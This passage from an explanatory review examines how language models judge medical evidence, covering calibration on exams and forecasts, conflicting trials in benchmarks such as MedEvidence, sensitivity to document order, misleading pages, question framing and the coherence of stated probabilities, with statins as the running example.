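Boie and colleagues found the largest errors in social and preventive medicine, at 14.1 points, and the smallest in questions about skin, at 4.1. This matters for statins because giving them to healthy people is preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% every time would show an average gap of about 2.4 points by chance, so chance could account for much of the skin figure but not for the 14.1 points. The errors on preventive questions may have been larger because those questions were harder or had less clear answers, which the researchers did not check.

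Other results conflict. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on the medical questions, while the open-weight model Mistral was close to 100% confident but got about half the answers right. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5's confidence correlated slightly negatively with its accuracy (−0.09). That test was too small to be strong evidence, since even another model's correlation of 0.18 was not statistically significant.

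Results outside medicine are similar. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy of 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 6.9 points, compared with 16.9 for the older Claude Sonnet 4, but a human tester had the lowest error. Calibration also varies among newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated unless the relevant evidence was buried. Frontier models can also be underconfident, as they can be about biological hypotheses.

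### Why an exam answer is different

A model's confidence in an exam answer is the probability that its answer matches the examiners'. Suppose an exam asks what the USPSTF concluded in 2022 about starting statins at 76 or over. The correct answer is that the evidence was insufficient, and a model can justifiably be 99% sure of that even though the evidence on the treatment was weak. Examiners also tend to avoid questions on which experts disagree, because those have no agreed answer to mark against.

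An answer about whether a treatment works involves two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a model is 90% sure that it remembers the trial results correctly, and claims with that kind of support prove true 70% of the time. If it has misremembered, suppose the claim has a 40% chance of being true. Its confidence in the claim should then be

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67

or 67%. An exam question about the trial results tests only the 90%. A model that stated 90% for the claim itself would be treating its good memory as if it were good evidence.

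PubMedQA, another of the tests that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used, comes closer to testing whether models can judge evidence. It gives a model the summary of a study with the conclusion removed and asks whether the answer to the study's question is yes, no or maybe. GPT-6 Sol got 78.2% right, about the same as a human annotator working alone. But it chose "maybe" for only 14 of the 55 questions on which the evidence was inconclusive. This is the error of overstating weak evidence, although with only 55 questions, the true rate of "maybe" answers in such cases could plausibly be from 16% to 38%. Each question also covers a single study, so the test does not show how models weigh studies that conflict.

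Calibration on exam questions did not carry over to this task. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho mainly studied Jev, a model that its developer trained specifically for calibration and that gives probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. Its calibration error was 6.3 points on the exam but 14.1 on the research summaries, where GPT-6 Sol had the same error. Jev recognised only 15 of the 55 inconclusive results.

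### Questions that resolve

AI systems do much better at forecasting events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares professional forecasters with bots built around language models. A typical question in 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The answers to such questions become public on a known date.

In the summer 2026 comparison, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This is a statistical tie, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The tie applies only to the best bots working as a team. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four professionals individually outscored every bot. The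 researchers who run ForecastBench, another comparison, concluded in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

Systems built on language models can therefore turn incomplete evidence into useful probabilities, so when models misgrade medical evidence, the cause need not be a general inability to handle uncertainty. Feedback probably explains part of the difference between forecasting and medicine. Metaculus scored 297 questions in the first five months of 2026, so a developer whose bot was overconfident could find out quickly and correct it. Nobody gets such feedback on whether statins are net beneficial for a healthy 75-year-old, because there is no set date when the answer will be known. Forecasting skill also may not carry over to medicine, because predicting car deliveries relies on past figures and recent news,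 while judging a treatment requires spotting flaws in how researchers ran their trials.

For some medical questions, testers can ask a model to forecast the results of a trial that has yet to report, such as PREVENTABLE, and score the forecast once the results are out. But no trial is likely to follow people through four decades on a statin, so a reader can only judge whether the model's confidence about the effects of such long use fits the evidence it cites.

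## What do models conclude when studies conflict?

When studies conflict, language models often reach a different conclusion from expert reviewers. Researchers have found that models trust weak studies, change their answers when the same documents come in a different order, and abandon well-established knowledge when a document contradicts it. Some newer models also refuse to choose between conflicting studies, even when reviewers think one side has better support.

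### How reviewers combine conflicting trials

Reviewers give each trial a weight, average the results and judge how much to trust the average. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Two trials compared two doses of the vaccine Shanchol with a placebo over two years. The risk ratio is the risk of cholera with the vaccine divided by the risk without it, so 0.24 means a 76% lower risk.

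| Trial | Participants | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight if the true effect is the same | Weight if the true effect varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya 2013 | 63,998 | 0.24 (0.19 to 0.30) | 65% | 51% |
| Qadri 2015 | 104,542 | 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74) | 35% | 49% |
| Pooled risk ratio | 168,540 | | 0.32 (0.27 to 0.38) | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81) |

The reviewers used the weights in the last column, which come from

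*w*ᵢ = 1 / (*s*ᵢ² + *τ*²)

where *s*ᵢ is the standard error of trial *i* and *τ*² is the estimated variation in the true effect between trials. They then averaged the logarithms of the risk ratios using these weights. Here *τ*² is 0.33, which is so much larger than either trial's *s*² (0.012 and 0.023) that the two trials count almost equally. If the reviewers had set *τ*² to zero, the first trial would have counted for more, despite having fewer participants, because its estimate is more precise.

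Allowing for the disagreement between trials hardly changes the average but makes the interval far wider. The reviewers concluded that the vaccine reduces cholera and graded the certainty as moderate. The formula does not account for how well researchers ran each trial, which reviewers consider when they grade the certainty.

Pooling can also reveal an effect that no single trial establishes. Three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, but the pooled result favoured continuous compressions, with a risk ratio of 1.21 (1.01 to 1.46). If the trials had been equally large and each had found a ratio of 1.21, each interval would have been about 0.88 to 1.66, which includes 1 (no effect), while the pooled interval would still exclude it. A model that Polzak and colleagues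 tested on this question noted that all three trials had found no significant difference and answered "no difference". It should have combined the trials' data rather than counted their individual results.

### The MedEvidence test

That question comes from MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions that Polzak and colleagues wrote from the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave each model the studies behind a conclusion, as abstracts or full articles, but not the review. The model had to choose one of five answers about an outcome such as survival.

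| Answer | When it counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Higher, or lower | The reviewers found a difference, even if they wrote only that the treatment "may" make one |
| No difference | The reviewers reported no difference, or no significant difference |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion |
| Insufficient data | No study had enough data on the question to analyse |

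In the conference version, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 got only 32.4% right without the studies, so its score depended on them and not only on recall of the reviews. Three clinicians who spent about ten minutes on each of 20 questions averaged 72%, but with so few questions their lead over DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance. Formatting errors also lowered some models' scores, and DeepSeek V3 lost one mark because it put the right answer in bold.

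Accuracy rose with the reviewers' certainty grade and with the share of studies that individually supported their answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies supported that answer and 41% when none did. However, Polzak and colleagues measured this support by having DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time. When a question had only one study, the model was doing nearly the same task twice, which inflates the gap. Two clinicians who repeated the one-study task agreed with the model's classifications 74% of the time.

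Models missed "uncertain effect" more often than any other answer. Every model had low recall for it, choosing it on only a small share of the questions where it was the correct answer. The better models seldom chose it and often confused it with "no difference".

Some of this confusion may come from the marking scheme. In one case, two trials conflicted on whether drains prevent fluid-filled cysts after surgery. DeepSeek V3 called the effect uncertain without trying to combine the trials. The reviewers had pooled them and found no significant difference, so the answer marked correct was "no difference". But "uncertain" can be the better description of a non-significant result with a wide confidence interval.

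Like other multiple-choice tests, MedEvidence does not penalise a model for sounding too sure, because "reduces" and "may reduce" both count as "lower".

### Trusting weak studies

One question that every model got wrong shows how a model can accept a study's result and miss its weaknesses. In a school trial, contacts of people with COVID-19 either took daily tests and kept attending or isolated for ten days. The models were asked whether the number of infections of any kind differed between the two groups, and the reviewers answered "uncertain effect".

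DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It cited a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, which it described as showing no significant difference. There are three problems with this answer:

- **Precision:** The interval allows for anything from 25% fewer infections with daily testing to 22% more, so it does not establish that the two policies are equivalent.
- **Missing data:** Staff test results were missing from 24% of the schools that used isolation and 17% of those that used daily testing. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but did not mention this.
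- **Wrong outcome:** The ratio covers only infections with symptoms, while the question was about all infections.

A calibrated answer would have been that one trial found similar rates of symptomatic infection, but that daily testing could plausibly have cut them by a quarter or raised them by a fifth.

Models also trusted small trials that found an effect. DeepSeek R1 concluded that the drug doxepin reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease because a trial had reported a significant result, but the reviewers considered the trial's 12 patients too few to support any conclusion. Models can sometimes notice such limits without help. On a question about a bowel disease in newborns, DeepSeek V3 pointed out that the only trial had 87 infants and two cases of the disease. It was the only model to correctly answer "uncertain effect".

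Polzak and colleagues tried to make models more sceptical by prompting them to act as Cochrane authors. The models had to summarise each study's design and participants, grade its evidence, and then answer from the summaries. The prompt helped the five weakest models but lowered the scores of several of the best, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Models still did worse on low-certainty evidence.

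This is weak evidence against asking models to grade studies, because the prompt also had them answer from summaries, which may have left out details they needed. The grading scale also ranked studies mostly by design, so it was little use for telling a good randomised trial from a poor one.

### Newer models

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but two benchmarks from November 2026 tested newer ones on similar tasks. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. The strongest models often scored above 85% when the abstracts agreed, when different study conditions explained the disagreement, or when the abstracts did not answer the question.

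The models did much worse on the 780 questions where the abstracts truly conflicted. On about a third of these, they wrongly attributed the conflict to differences in study conditions. The researchers then told the models that the conflict was real and asked them to commit to the better-supported conclusion while mentioning the opposing findings. Their conclusions still matched the reference label only 4% to 34% of the time. In an automated analysis of failed answers, 69% failed because the model did not commit to a main conclusion.

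These figures probably overstate how often the models were wrong. One question was about how ANP, a heart hormone, affects renin, an enzyme from the kidney. Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin, and others found that it inhibits it. The reference label is "inhibits", but a careful scientist might not choose between them from a few abstracts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues kept only questions for which their reviewers thought one conclusion was clearly better supported, but they report that the stronger models sometimes chose a different conclusion that also had support. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, helped build the questions, took the test and was the main judge of the answers, though the researchers checked its judgements against Gemini's.

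The refusal to choose seems to contradict MedEvidence, where models were reluctant to answer "uncertain", but the question format may explain the difference. A model that has to pick one of five options tends to pick a definite one, while a model that writes freely can describe both sides without choosing between them. Either response can come from failing to weigh the studies.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested whether models could find the evidence as well as interpret it. Four open-weight models searched the medical literature to answer 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its conclusion, certainty, harms and sources.

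When the models could find the Cochrane review, they averaged 0.84 to 0.90. When Gumus hid the review and allowed only studies published before the reviewers' search date, they averaged 0.32 to 0.57. These models were much better at reporting a review's findings than at reviewing the studies themselves, though a limit on how long they could search may explain part of the drop.

When the review was available, the models' most common fault was wording that did not match the review's certainty grade. This occurred in 19% to 33% of answers, depending on the model, and in 78% of these cases the wording was too strong. Gumus drafted the scoring criteria alone, and physicians have not finished reviewing them.

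### Following the order of the documents

Ideally, the order in which a model reads two documents should not affect its conclusion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why. For two independent documents,

odds after reading = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂

where the odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and each *L* is how many times likelier that document would be if the answer were yes. Multiplying *L*₁ by *L*₂ gives the same product in either order. If two equally reliable documents contradict each other, their effects cancel out and the reader should return to their original view.

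*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 920 cases, each with a yes-or-no health question, an answer based on scientific evidence, and two web pages that take opposite sides. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) used this test on six small open-weight models and also measured their confidence from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no".

| Pages supplied | Accuracy, average of six models | Calibration error, average of six models | Accuracy, GPT-4o |
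|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 points | 77.5% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 5.7 points | 97.5% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 45.6 points | 64.5% |
| Correct page, then incorrect | 82.5% | 8.4 points | 94.5% |
| Incorrect page, then correct | 71.4% | 16.8 points | 81.1% |

Putting the incorrect page first cut the six models' average accuracy by 11 percentage points. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 25.2% of answers changed. On average, about 15% of answers went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Average confidence fell by only about 1 point, so the calibration error doubled. Users could not have told from a model's confidence that reversing the page order would have changed its answer.

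One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of almost 100% when the correct page came first, and gave "no" almost 100% when the incorrect page came first. Neither page justified such certainty. Han and colleagues quote a passage from the "correct" page which says that workouts can raise HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, another blood fat. That is not the same as lowering cholesterol. The other page says that exercise does not directly lower cholesterol. A careful reader might have concluded that the two pages hardly conflict and that the answer depends on which blood fat the question means.

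The size of the order effect varies between models. Phi-4 lost 19 points when the incorrect page came first, but Qwen3.5-9B lost only 2, which could be chance. GPT-4o lost 13 points but still did better with both pages than with none, so its answers must have depended partly on the pages' content. In Zhang, Bornet and colleagues' own tests, one small medical model did better when the correct page came last, so models do not always favour the first page. Polzak and colleagues shuffled the studies in MedEvidence and found no significant change for any of the five models they tested.

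A model may have some reason to favour the first page, since search engines are designed to put better results first. In this experiment, though, the researchers chose an order unrelated to quality.

The test also limited the models to answering "yes" or "no", so they could not point out that the pages disagreed. The 920 cases come from only 81 questions, so the results are less certain than the number of cases suggests.

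Han and colleagues trained a program to predict when a model would be confidently wrong, and combined its prediction with the model's own confidence to decide when the model should decline to answer. When the incorrect page came first and the system answered about half of the questions, accuracy was about 10 points higher than with confidence alone. But they trained a separate program for each arrangement of pages, and a real system would not know which page was correct. With so few distinct questions, the programs may also have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong.

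### Ignoring what is already known

The "incorrect page only" row in the table shows that a single page can also mislead models, even though order plays no part. The six models answered 82.4% of the questions correctly without help, but only 42.5% after reading one misleading web page. Qwen3.5-9B, which order barely affected, fell from 87.2% to 36.5%. The prompt told models to answer from the page, so some of this drop comes from models following instructions.

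In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear conclusions and changed only the name of the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports. The replacements were invented words such as "blirbex", unrelated drugs, everyday objects such as a bowling ball, and poisons or illegal drugs such as mustard gas and heroin. They gave the altered questions and reports to nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer.

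Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the altered treatments. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatments, and no model refused to answer. A prompt that encouraged scepticism made "uncertain" more common, but each model still chose it, on average, at most 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

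In its written reasoning, one model calculated the results for patients assigned to a "ladder" without comment. Another suggested that "SIM card" might refer to some flat, absorbable material. A third objected that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability, but such objections were rare when the models had trial reports. For the poisons and illegal drugs, up to 80% of the reasoning showed no sign that the model had noticed anything wrong.

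Some of these answers were reasonable. A reader who sees "blirbex" in a trial report could assume it is a new drug, and one of the unrelated drugs might have a second use. The objects and poisons are the better test, because no ordinary trial report should persuade anyone that a bowling ball benefits patients. Several of the nine models were small or old, so current frontier models may do better.

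### When to defer to the supplied evidence

Bayes' rule helps show when a model should defer to a study. Suppose a trial report is ten times more likely to appear if a treatment works than if it does not. For an unfamiliar drug with a 50% chance of working, the report raises the probability to 91%. For a treatment with a one-in-a-million chance, such as using a toaster to treat high blood pressure, the report raises the probability only to about one in 100,000. In that case, someone is far more likely to have made up or garbled the report than the treatment is to work.

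A model should therefore usually defer to evidence when the evidence is good and its own knowledge is weak or out of date. For example, a model trained before the STAREE results came out should become more confident that statins prevent cardiovascular events in healthy older people if a user supplies those results. Deferring to a good systematic review is also sensible. In Gumus's test, 2.3% of answers failed when the model had read the available review, compared with 29.8% when it had never retrieved it, though the missed reviews may have covered harder questions.

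A model should defer much less to a weak source that contradicts strong evidence. If a user pastes in an article claiming that statins commonly cause memory loss, the model should give more weight to the double-blind trials, which found no significant increase. But it should not dismiss the article outright, because the article might describe a rare effect that the trials missed.

The right response also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of an article needs to know what it claims, even if the claim is false. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually be faithful to the documents they receive, but think models should question improbable evidence, as a health professional would. A model can do both by attributing the claim to its source and then giving its own assessment. For the article on memory loss, it could write: "The article says that statins commonly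 cause memory loss. Large blinded trials found no such effect, so this is probably wrong, although the trials could have missed a rare effect."

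## Why does the answer change with the wording of the question?

Language models sometimes reach different conclusions about a treatment when only the wording of the question changes. Wording that suggests one answer without changing the evidence is called framing. But models also change their conclusions when someone repeats the same question, and in a large medical experiment from April 2026, this random variation caused far more disagreement than framing did.

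### Opposite wordings, identical trials

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, wrote pairs of questions about the treatments in 368 Cochrane reviews. One question in each pair was worded in favour of the treatment and the other against it, as in "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" They wrote 16 pairs for each review. Twelve were single questions about matters such as effectiveness, safety, cost or a friend's experience, and four formed a conversation. Another 726 pairs in plainer language brought the total to 6,614.

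Eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered the questions. For both questions in a pair, the models received the same trial abstracts, about five per review, so differences in the evidence could not explain differences in the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer meant that the treatment made a given outcome higher, lower or no different, or that the effect was uncertain. Two answers counted as agreeing if Gemini put them in the same category. As a baseline, the researchers asked the positive question twice and compared the two answers.

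| Questions | Agreement, same wording twice | Agreement, opposite wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Single questions only | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Conversations only | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |
| Two question types, technical language | 76.1% | 71.5% | 4.6 points |
| The same two types, plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 points |

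Opposite wordings lowered agreement for all eight models and every type of question, with the largest drop between "How effective" and "How ineffective". The significance test apparently treated all pairs as independent, although many came from the same review, so the effect is somewhat less certain than the test result suggests. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because agreement fell in every model.

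The researchers expected plain language to make models more sensitive to framing, but found no significant difference between plain and technical wording. One plain version replaced "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" with "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". The test covered only two question types, the plain questions had no spelling mistakes or emotional language, and the models had the same technical abstracts either way. A model that has to find its own sources might do worse with a plainly worded question.

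### How much is chance?

About 24 in 100 pairs of answers disagreed when the questions had the same wording, and 28 in 100 disagreed when the wording was opposite, so framing added only about 4 disagreements per 100 pairs. Most of the conflicts between answers to opposite versions of a question in this test would have been expected without any change of wording. A chatbot user who gets such a conflict may therefore be wrong to blame the wording.

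Agreement rates make the effect of framing look smaller than it is, because random variation hides part of it. Suppose a model can reach only two conclusions, "it works" and "it doesn't". If it concludes "it works" with probability *p* after the positive question and *q* after the negative one, the two answers agree with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When the wording is the same, *q* equals *p*, and an agreement rate of 76.2% gives a *p* of about 86%. When the wordings are opposite, the agreement rate of 72.0% then gives a *q* of about 80%. On these assumptions, the negative wording lowers the chance of a favourable conclusion by about 6 percentage points. The same calculation for the conversations gives a drop of about 10 points.

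This calculation assumes that every question is equally uncertain, which is unlikely. A model would also agree with itself 76.2% of the time if it always reached the same conclusion on about 52% of the questions and chose between two conclusions at random on the rest. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to ask each question many times, not twice.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the judge, Gemini. If it misread 13% of answers at random, agreement would fall to about 76% even if the models never changed their conclusions. Yun and colleagues tested Gemini on 216 MedEvidence questions, and it got 66.7% right. They argue that classifying a single answer is easier than combining several studies, which is plausible, but they did not systematically check Gemini's judgements against people's.

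The judge also used only one outcome per review, such as whether more arthritis patients improved. An answer about cost or safety might not mention that outcome, so the judge would have to guess. And under the four categories, a shift from "lower" to "uncertain" counts as much as a disagreement as a reversal from "lower" to "higher".

Errors by the judge would affect both agreement rates, so they probably don't explain the gap between them. But the baseline repeated only positive questions, and answers to negative questions may vary more. That would lower agreement even if the models did not lean towards the answer suggested by the wording. A second baseline of repeated negative questions would test this. The agreement rates also do not show which way the conclusions moved.

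### Longer conversations

In the conversations, a simulated patient first asked how effective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's success with it and positive testimonials online. Next the patient asked for confirmation that the treatment was safe, and finally promised to go ahead "as you recommended". The negative version had the same four steps, but the treatment had failed for the friend and the patient decided to avoid it.

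For most models, but not GPT-5.1 or one version of the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1, the gap between the baseline and the opposite wordings grew as the conversation went on. Each reply depends on the earlier turns, including the model's own answers, so a slight lean at the start can influence all later replies. This could also explain why repeated conversations agreed slightly more often than repeated single questions, though the experiment did not test this.

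The 7.7-point gap does not isolate the effect of repetition. The conversations began with the question about effectiveness, the type most sensitive to framing when asked alone. The later turns added the patient's own opinion, and that kind of pressure can change answers regardless of repetition.

### One correct answer and sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured random variation and sensitivity to wording separately. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but test the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers calculated how often a model would be right once, four times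 in a row on one question, and 16 times in a row across a family, with four answers to each question.

| Model | One answer right | Four out of four on one question | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread randomly across the questions, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because most of its mistakes fell on a few questions it got wrong almost every time. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

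Repeating a question reveals inconsistent answers, but a model that misreads the wording the same way every time will look reliable until someone rewords the question. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any wrong answer had only one question that produced wrong answers, so a tester who used a single wording could easily have missed the problem.

These failure rates do not carry over to medicine. Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that at least one of seven models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The questions also have known answers, whereas on a contested question a model can answer consistently and still overstate the evidence.

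### What could make wording matter?

One possible cause is a presupposition, an assumption built into the question. "Why do statins cause memory loss?" presupposes that they do, although blinded trials found no significant increase in memory loss. A model that answers the question as asked accepts that assumption.

Patients do ask questions that rest on false assumptions. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from an online forum. In each case, clinicians had corrected a false or unsafe assumption instead of simply answering. For example, a person who has found a small lump might ask for the best treatments for lymphoma, which nobody has diagnosed. The five models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, often answered the original question even when they had noticed the problem. Yun and colleagues cite similar research on cancer questions, in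 which leading models corrected false presuppositions less than half the time.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of framing separately. Nine open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions about legal problems, personal finance and medical cases. Some questions named one of the options, for example by asking whether the patient had a particular disease. Others stressed a fact from the case that pointed towards one option, such as a single test result. The table averages the results across the nine models.

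| What the question contained | Accuracy when it pointed to the correct option | Accuracy when it pointed to a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| A named option | 80% | 44% |
| A stressed fact | 80% | 74% |
| Both | 82% | 47% |

Naming an option made a 36-point difference, while stressing a fact made a 6-point difference. Random variation does not explain this, because the models always chose the most probable token. But only a fifth of the cases were medical, the models had to answer in a few tokens without reasoning first, and none had more than 70 billion parameters. The result for stressed facts is also hard to interpret, because even the facts chosen to mislead seem to have raised accuracy above the 55% to 62% that the models scored on neutral questions.

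A second possible cause is that models have learned to agree. People tend to say "yes" to survey statements whatever they believe, and models learn from text that people wrote. However, Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a tendency towards "no" in five models that answered questions about legal texts. When an English question changed from a choice such as "valid or void" to "Is this clause valid?", every model chose the negative answer more often, by 31% to 203%. When the question became "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", four of the five still favoured "no", although "no" now meant that the clause was valid.

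A simple habit of answering "yes" can't produce that pattern. A preference for "no" isn't universal either. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and most of the models Kim and colleagues tested did better on yes-or-no questions when the correct answer was "yes". Models may still agree with what a user seems to believe, which is different from favouring a particular word.

Wording could also affect which documents a model retrieves. A search for "statins memory loss" may return mostly pages by people who believe in the link, while a search for "statin side effects blinded trials" should return the pooled trial data. The effect could be large, because a single misleading web page roughly halved the accuracy of six models in a test by Han and colleagues. But the evidence that framing leads to one-sided searches is indirect. Yun and colleagues ruled out this cause in their study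 by supplying the abstracts, and they warn that framing may matter more when a system searches with the patient's own words. A direct test would record the searches a model makes for opposite wordings and compare the pages it retrieves.

Finally, a model may select different facts from the same evidence. It could lead with the 30% reduction in cardiovascular events if asked whether statins help healthy people over 70, but with the lack of a clear effect on survival if asked whether they are pointless. Both answers would be accurate, but they could leave readers with opposite impressions.

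Yun and colleagues looked for signs of such selection by measuring how much paired answers overlapped in the trials and numbers they cited. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was smaller for opposite wordings than for repeated ones by at most 0.04 for trials and 0.08 for numbers. This is at most weak evidence against selective emphasis, because framing changed the conclusion in only about 4 pairs in 100. Even if those pairs had shared half as many citations as usual, the average would hardly have moved. The check also didn't measure the order of the facts or the space each one got.

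### Do the two probabilities add up to one?

A tester can measure one effect of wording without knowing the right answer. A treatment either works, in some defined sense, or it does not, so the probabilities of the two claims should add up to one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "statins prevent heart attacks in healthy people over 70" and, in a new conversation, 0.4 to "statins do not prevent heart attacks in healthy people over 70". Then

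0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2

and the two answers are incoherent by 0.2. At least one of them must be wrong as a statement of the same belief, though the test can't show which.

Betting on incoherent probabilities can guarantee a loss. De Finetti treated a probability as the fair price of a bet. Someone using this model's probabilities as prices would pay 80 pence for a bet that pays £1 if statins prevent heart attacks, and 40 pence for one that pays £1 if they don't. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the bettor spends £1.20 to receive £1 and loses 20 pence either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

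The model would also get a better Brier score by moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.7 and 0.3.

| Probabilities given | Average Brier score if statins work | Average Brier score if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Lower scores are better, so the coherent pair wins in both cases. Averaging answers across wordings is one way to reach such a pair.

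In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran this test on 160 items, including 60 research summaries from PubMedQA. They asked in separate requests for the probability that a label such as "inconclusive" applied and the probability that it did not. For Jev, the model trained for calibration, the sum of the two differed from one by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as its random variation would produce. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities as numbers and 0.293 when the researchers used its token probabilities. In 196 of 480 pairs, its token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its opposite. Newer or larger models may do better, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on this kind of test.

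A model can pass this test and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model that gives 0.99 to a false claim and 0.01 to its opposite passes perfectly. On the research summaries alone, Jev missed by only 0.036, yet Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that it had a calibration error of 14.1 points on questions from the same source. The test is most useful for questions that no trial will settle, such as the effects of taking a statin for four decades, because it can be used without knowing the correct answer.

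Irrelevant remarks can make a model less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast share prices and calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against each model's probabilities. With their main model, GPT-OSS-120B, most of the irrelevant remarks they tried increased this profit, including remarks that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. The model answered 95% of the questions the same way on all five tries, so random variation was not the main cause. Random variation mattered much more in the medical experiment, which suggests that its importance relative to wording depends on the model and the task.

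Models are more coherent when one prompt asks about both an event and its opposite, as Andrews and Sarkar found. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), a Gemma model that reasoned about both sides of a dice question in one prompt almost always gave probabilities that added up to one, and they were also more accurate. But a model can make its probabilities add up by subtracting the first from one, so coherence within a single reply is weaker evidence of a stable judgement than coherence between separate conversations.

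### When should the answer change?

The coherence test works only if the two questions are exact opposites, and many pairs are not. Yun and colleagues paired "Are there scientific studies showing caffeine is good for asthma?" with a version that asked about harm. The answer to both could be yes, because a drug can improve one outcome and worsen another. Statins prevent heart attacks and also raise the risk of diabetes, so a model that describes the benefit in one answer and the side effect in the other has not contradicted itself. The probabilities of "helps" and "harms" also don't have to add up to one, since a treatment may do neither. "Does it work?" and "Does it not work?" are closer to exact opposites, and agreement fell for that pair too.

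Wording can also reveal something about the person the question concerns. Someone who asks "Is it too late for my mother to start a statin?" probably has an older woman in mind, and perhaps a frail one. The model should then mention that few frail people joined the trials, which it might leave out of an answer about a healthy 60-year-old. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that separate requests give a model separate contexts, so the rules of probability alone do not force the answers to match. They should still match when the difference in context is irrelevant to the claim, such as a mention of the user's phone battery. The mother's age is relevant because it may alter how much she would benefit, though not what the trials found.

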